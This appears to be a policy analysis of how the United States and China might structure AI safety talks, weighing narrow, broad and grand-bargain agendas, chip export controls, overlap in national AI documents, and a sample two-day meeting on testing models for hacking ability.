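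Several others make similar proposals. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) would start with how to test models for extreme risks. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests a single subject, what developers must do before release. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan proposes three: non-binding guidelines for releasing frontier models, limited information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. The guidelines would stop criminals from picking whichever country's model has the loosest safeguards.

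Supporters of a short agenda assume that both governments already want to prevent these dangers, so neither needs a concession in return. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce it, but each already meant to keep humans in charge. Neither country gave anything up by making that commitment, though, whereas a developer that holds back a dangerous model loses customers. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with a dangerous model. If he is right, Chinese officials could agree about a danger and still do little. Self-interest will probably lead both sides to exchange information, but not to accept limits.

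They also assume that specialists can treat the dangers as technical problems. Testing a model raises technical questions, such as how many attempts to give it, but whether its developer may then publish the weights is not a technical question. Under MacCarthy and Schonander's rules, specialists could establish that an open-weight model is dangerous, but at first they could not discuss whether anyone should release it.

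The argument for leaving out chips is stronger. In January 2024 Graham Webster and Ryan Hass proposed three subjects in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*: military AI, safe ways to share data, and common standards for labelling AI-generated content. They warned that the talks would stall if China used them to attack export controls or if the United States used them to condemn Chinese surveillance. Four months later, delegates in Geneva spent part of their time on such complaints. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who wants a broader agenda than most Americans do, told AFP that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere, TAG24 reported.

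But leaving chips off the agenda favours Washington, which keeps its controls without having to defend them. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) makes the modest request that, in return, no new sanctions or technology restrictions be introduced just before a session. The American chip rule of November, which took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit, was the kind of measure she had hoped to avoid.

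There is less evidence that small successes lead to larger ones. Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier US–China dialogues that regular meetings with a narrow scope can survive, but such meetings can continue for years without taking on harder subjects. Webster and Hass suggested an understanding that only humans should decide to launch nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi reached one ten months later. The two governments then held no known talks on AI for 18 months.

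### Development, access and other countries

Chinese officials usually describe the dialogue more broadly. In May 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should promote the "development and governance" of AI. The state-linked account 玉渊谭天 said the November session should let China participate fully and make more countries' voices heard. Two years earlier, Xue Lan of Tsinghua had named both access and safety as subjects for cooperation, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China can work together on AI despite the barriers* (2024).

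Chinese scholars disagree about how broad the agenda should be. Concordia AI summarised their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun would add employment, climate change and public health to the shared dangers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants a limited list of high-risk subjects but a voice for developing countries. Xiao sorts the subjects into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and wider social effects such as harm to children. She concedes that Beijing has not published a clear agenda, which leaves Washington to propose many of the items.

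The best argument for a broader agenda is that China should not have to discuss only what Americans fear. Cai says China would not accept being "folded passively" into American rules. The state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for the September talks in a post, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Washington should distinguish genuine security threats from commercial competition and show that its rules also bind American companies. Both conditions are reasonable. The think tank points out that Washington had already restricted American models such as Mythos but not Chinese open models. But an agenda of two subjects would also be fair if China chose one of them.

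Xiao expects social effects to be the easiest subject and a good way to show goodwill. American officials could learn from China's detailed rules on companion chatbots and on labelling AI-generated content. But goodwill on an easy subject doesn't necessarily help with a hard one. Officials held their farm talks on schedule in late November, yet neither government has published anything about the AI session planned for the same week. Each country can also protect its own children and workers without the other's help, but it needs that help to deal with an AI agent that crosses the border.

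Access is harder to dismiss as a subject, because many Chinese officials suspect that "safety" is another way to hold their country back. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) describes this suspicion as Beijing's main concern about the talks. But "access" can mean affordable AI for poor countries or American technology for Chinese companies. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander agree with the consultant Paul Triolo that granting such access is now politically impossible in Washington. If Chinese delegates asked for it, they would in effect reopen the dispute over chips.

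Other countries will suffer if a dangerous model spreads, but the US and China can't speak for them, and Trump rejects global regulation. Sun's more practical idea is to extend the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia. Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, so the main task would be to persuade Russia. The US and China could also publish any testing guidance they agree on, so that other countries could use it without attending the talks.

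### One large bargain

Some people think exchanging good practice is far too small a response to the danger. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China in May 2026 that he wants both governments to review powerful models before release and to stop companies from publishing the models' weights. He argues that other countries would have to follow because none of them can build the whole technology alone. He would consider loosening chip controls if China wanted that in return.

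*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computing power used to train a model, ban dangerous research, and track chips to catch cheating. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) urged Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China. Even Jeremie Harris, an analyst known for his hard line on China, has said that a treaty may have to be considered, according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*.

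The Center for American Progress takes a middle position. It wants the two governments to discuss slowing frontier development, but doesn't propose offering China chips in return. On 8 September, Bessent had rejected a pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". That is a reason to ask Beijing, since only its answer could show whether he is right.

Mallaby is right that sharing test methods doesn't make it possible to recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China in Biden's White House, disagrees with him about chips. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire agreed that the United States should aim to limit powerful open models.

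It is less clear that Beijing would concede much in exchange for chips. Chinese companies want them. McGuire says they all complain of too little computing power, and he estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much of it as Nvidia this year. But when Trump allowed sales of high-end chips in December 2025 in return for 25% of the revenue, Chinese authorities reportedly decided to limit purchases, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Washington might have asked for concessions on safety instead of revenue. Better chips would tempt Beijing more, but supplying them would also give up more of the US lead.

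Sheehan objects that China would carry out safety measures badly if it adopted them only as a concession. This is probably true of testing, which takes constant effort, but some concessions made in a trade do work, such as China's cooperation on fentanyl after Washington lifted its restrictions on a police institute. A ban on publishing certain model weights would work similarly, because outsiders could easily see whether a company had put them online.

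The order of delivery would still be a problem, because Washington can't take back chips it has delivered, while China could allow open releases again the next day. Licensing the chips in stages would help, but even one forbidden release would be permanent.

Mallaby's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow supported although they distrusted each other. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told him that the comparison is poor, because a bomb looks different from a reactor, while the same AI model can do both harmless and dangerous work. The treaty also mainly restrained countries that had no nuclear weapons. An AI bargain would restrain the United States' and China's own companies, which is much harder to win support for at home.

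Mallaby isn't sure China would agree. He became more hopeful after about 30 conversations there in eight days, but his translator warned him that the Communist Party mostly wanted to accelerate. The superintelligence proposal also acknowledges a technical weakness, which is that it would work less well as AI advances. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, chip tracking will detect less of that training.

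The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the opposite argument, treating America's chip policy as an obstacle to any global safety framework. On this view, the two governments can't make progress on safety until they have dealt with chips. The chip controls surely add to Chinese distrust, but Beijing agreed to the nuclear statement, the dialogue and the incident channel while the controls were in force.

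### Few talks or none

Few prominent figures oppose talks entirely. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes close. He said in Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?* that he currently saw no path to talks and expected them to involve intellectual property theft. McGuire distrusts Beijing at least as much, but would accept a dialogue limited to safety if Washington tightened export controls at the same time. Seth Center, in his NPR interview republished by WVIA, raised the possibility of limited cooperation on narrow security risks.

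At Geneva, Chinese delegates openly asked for a change in American policy on chip controls but didn't get it. Sceptics often cite the meeting as proof that China uses safety talks to get technology, but openly asking for a policy change isn't theft. In McGuire's account, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about the controls, and Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander give a similar account. Officials from China's specialist ministries also attended, though.

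A real technical exchange carries a greater risk of theft. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a method improves a model's safety against how much it improves the model's capabilities. If a method made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Washington should want even an adversary to use it. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, but specialists could still decide against sharing methods that would clearly add more capability than safety.

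Others say that China doesn't keep its promises. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* gives the example of a 2015 agreement not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, which did not last and which neither side could enforce. This is a good reason to avoid similar promises about AI, but a weaker objection to comparing test methods, which requires no promises. However, talks without commitments also achieve less.

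Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also describes the fear that long talks serve mainly to delay other action. Talks haven't stopped Washington from restricting technology, as the November chip rule showed. A more serious worry is that a president who can point to a dialogue with Beijing may feel less pressure to make American companies test their models properly. A deadline and a written product would make it easier to see when a dialogue is making no progress.

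McGuire argues that pressure would do more than persuasion. He thinks that if Washington closed the loopholes in its export controls, the American lead could grow from eight months to 18 or 24, and Beijing would then fear American models enough to accept limits on Chinese ones. But a wider gap could just as well make Beijing race harder. McGuire also writes that Chinese strategists blame arms control for weakening the Soviet Union, and Kimmel notes that China is building up its nuclear forces rather than negotiating from behind.

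The gap seems to be closing for now. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores this autumn, down from 15% early in the year. McGuire may be right that the controls will hurt more as models need more chips, but Chinese models are already good enough to be dangerous. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the safety of AI systems concerns the United States wherever they are built.

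Not talking also carries risks. The Korea Times, citing research by Concordia AI, reports that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. Without talks, American officials will find it harder to learn what the other five do, and will probably assume the worst.

### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence on which concerns the two countries share. They read 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. They marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI, then judged how closely the two countries' views matched.

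| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little transparency for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain | Model evaluations, including simulated attacks; outside audits; registration; labelling AI-generated content |
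| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; trial schemes |

"Moderate" can hide large differences in how the two countries test models. Biden's executive order on AI called for evaluating how much a model would help a weapon maker beyond what the internet already offers. A Chinese state think tank also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it treated them as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. Officials could therefore agree to test for "chemical risks" and then run quite different tests.

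The study is also dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues gathered the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. Chinese researchers have since become more interested in frontier safety. According to Concordia AI, their monthly output of papers on it grew by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The overlap on dangerous capabilities may therefore be larger now, although the American position has changed too.

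The two sets of documents are not quite comparable either. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, while companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese ones, so to some extent the study compares Biden's White House with Alibaba and Tencent. Two of the researchers independently rated each overlap and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate a formal measure of their agreement, so readers can't tell how often a "moderate" rating was a close call.

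Siddiqui and colleagues themselves warn that dialogue may not be most valuable where there is common ground. They would leave reliability, where overlap is strong, to discussions on technical standards. They would have governments discuss dangerous capabilities and non-state actors, although the overlap on dangerous capabilities is only moderate.

### Three tests for choosing a subject

A good subject for the talks is one that worries both governments, that they can safely discuss with a rival, and on which agreement would make a real difference. Few subjects do well on all three. The ratings below draw on Siddiqui and colleagues for shared concern and on Bucknall and colleagues for the safety of sharing, and rely on some judgement where neither study covers a subject.

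| Subject | Shared concern | Safety of sharing | Usefulness if agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of ordinary AI products | Strong | High | Modest, since customers already demand it |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Moderate | High | Modest |
| Effects on children and jobs | Probably strong | High | Low, since each country can act alone |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | Moderate | High for the study design, low for questions and answers | High |
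| Tests for hacking ability | Moderate | Fairly high with public models | High |
| Keeping AI agents under control | Growing | Mixed | High |
| Limits on computing power | Weak | Mixed, because inspectors may see secrets | Potentially very high |

An official who looked only for shared concern would start with reliability, while one who cared most about secrecy might choose labels or children. The order was different in Kimmel's poll, which asked American veterans of official talks with China and participants in unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve subjects from 1 to 5 on chance of progress and on value. The subjects with the highest combined ratings were chemical, biological and nuclear threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

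The former negotiators thought progress was more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about almost every subject. This may be because its members know more about AI, or because they have less experience of failing to reach agreement with Beijing.

Usefulness should matter most in choosing the first subjects, because officials can make a sensitive subject safer by discussing only part of it, but they can't make a trivial subject important. Shared concern need only be strong enough for both sides to do the work. These criteria favour tests of whether AI could help with hacking or biological misuse, and methods for controlling AI agents, over child safety or labelling AI-generated content, even though a first session on either of those would probably be friendlier.

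Two subjects are enough to begin with. Kimmel also suggests a working group on one or two. With five subjects, a two-day meeting would have about three hours for each, and consecutive interpretation would take up roughly half of that. Delegates could read out their positions but would not have time to find out why their test results differ. Washington could choose one subject and Beijing the other, for instance hacking tests and the risk grading that 玉渊谭天 proposed.

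### A two-day meeting on models that can hack

Suppose the two governments devote a meeting to open-weight models that can attack computer networks. Supporters of a short agenda might plan it like this.

Three weeks beforehand, each side sends a four-page paper on how it tests such models. Each side also tests the same two public models, one American and one Chinese, and sends its results. Each delegation has six testers, a lawyer, interpreters and one official who can report to Bessent or He Lifeng. The Americans come mainly from CAISI, and the Chinese from the national computer emergency response team and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

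- **First morning:** When can a model attack a network by itself? Is one success in ten attempts enough, and does it count if nobody was defending the network?
- **First afternoon:** Why did the two sides get different scores for the same model? They might have allowed different amounts of time, or one side's software might have failed.
- **Second morning:** How hard should testers try to remove a model's safeguards before they call it safe? Delegates discuss the time and skill involved, but not the instructions that work.
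- **Second afternoon:** The delegates draft a two-page note on what every test report should state, such as the number of attempts, the tools and whether the safeguards were on. They list what they still disagree about and set a date to compare results on another model.

The subject would stay the same under the other two approaches, but the meeting would change a good deal.

| | A few dangers | Broader agenda | Large bargain |
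|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Test methods and results | Shorter test papers; proposals on access and on help for poorer countries | Draft limits on releases; a schedule of chip licences; a plan for checking both |
| Participants | Mostly testers | Testers, industry and development officials, observers from other countries | Bessent, He Lifeng, export control officials, lawyers and a few testers |
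| Main question | Why do our results differ? | Who can defend themselves against these models? | What would each side give up? |
| Intended product | A note on how to report tests | A statement of principles and offers of training | An outline of a staged exchange |
| Likeliest failure | Nobody uses the note | Each subject gets too little time | The two sides can't agree on a price |

A broader meeting could produce something useful to, for example, a Kenyan hospital with no specialists to test its software. But it would leave perhaps half a day for comparing results, and Chinese delegates would probably ask for access to Mythos, which the Americans would refuse.

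In two days, negotiators of a large bargain could at best find out whether a deal was worth pursuing. They might agree that China would hold back any model above a certain level of hacking ability in return for a certain number of chips, but someone would then have to measure that ability. If American testers put a Chinese model above the limit and Chinese testers put it below, the bargain would collapse over how to measure hacking ability, which the short agenda covers on the first afternoon.
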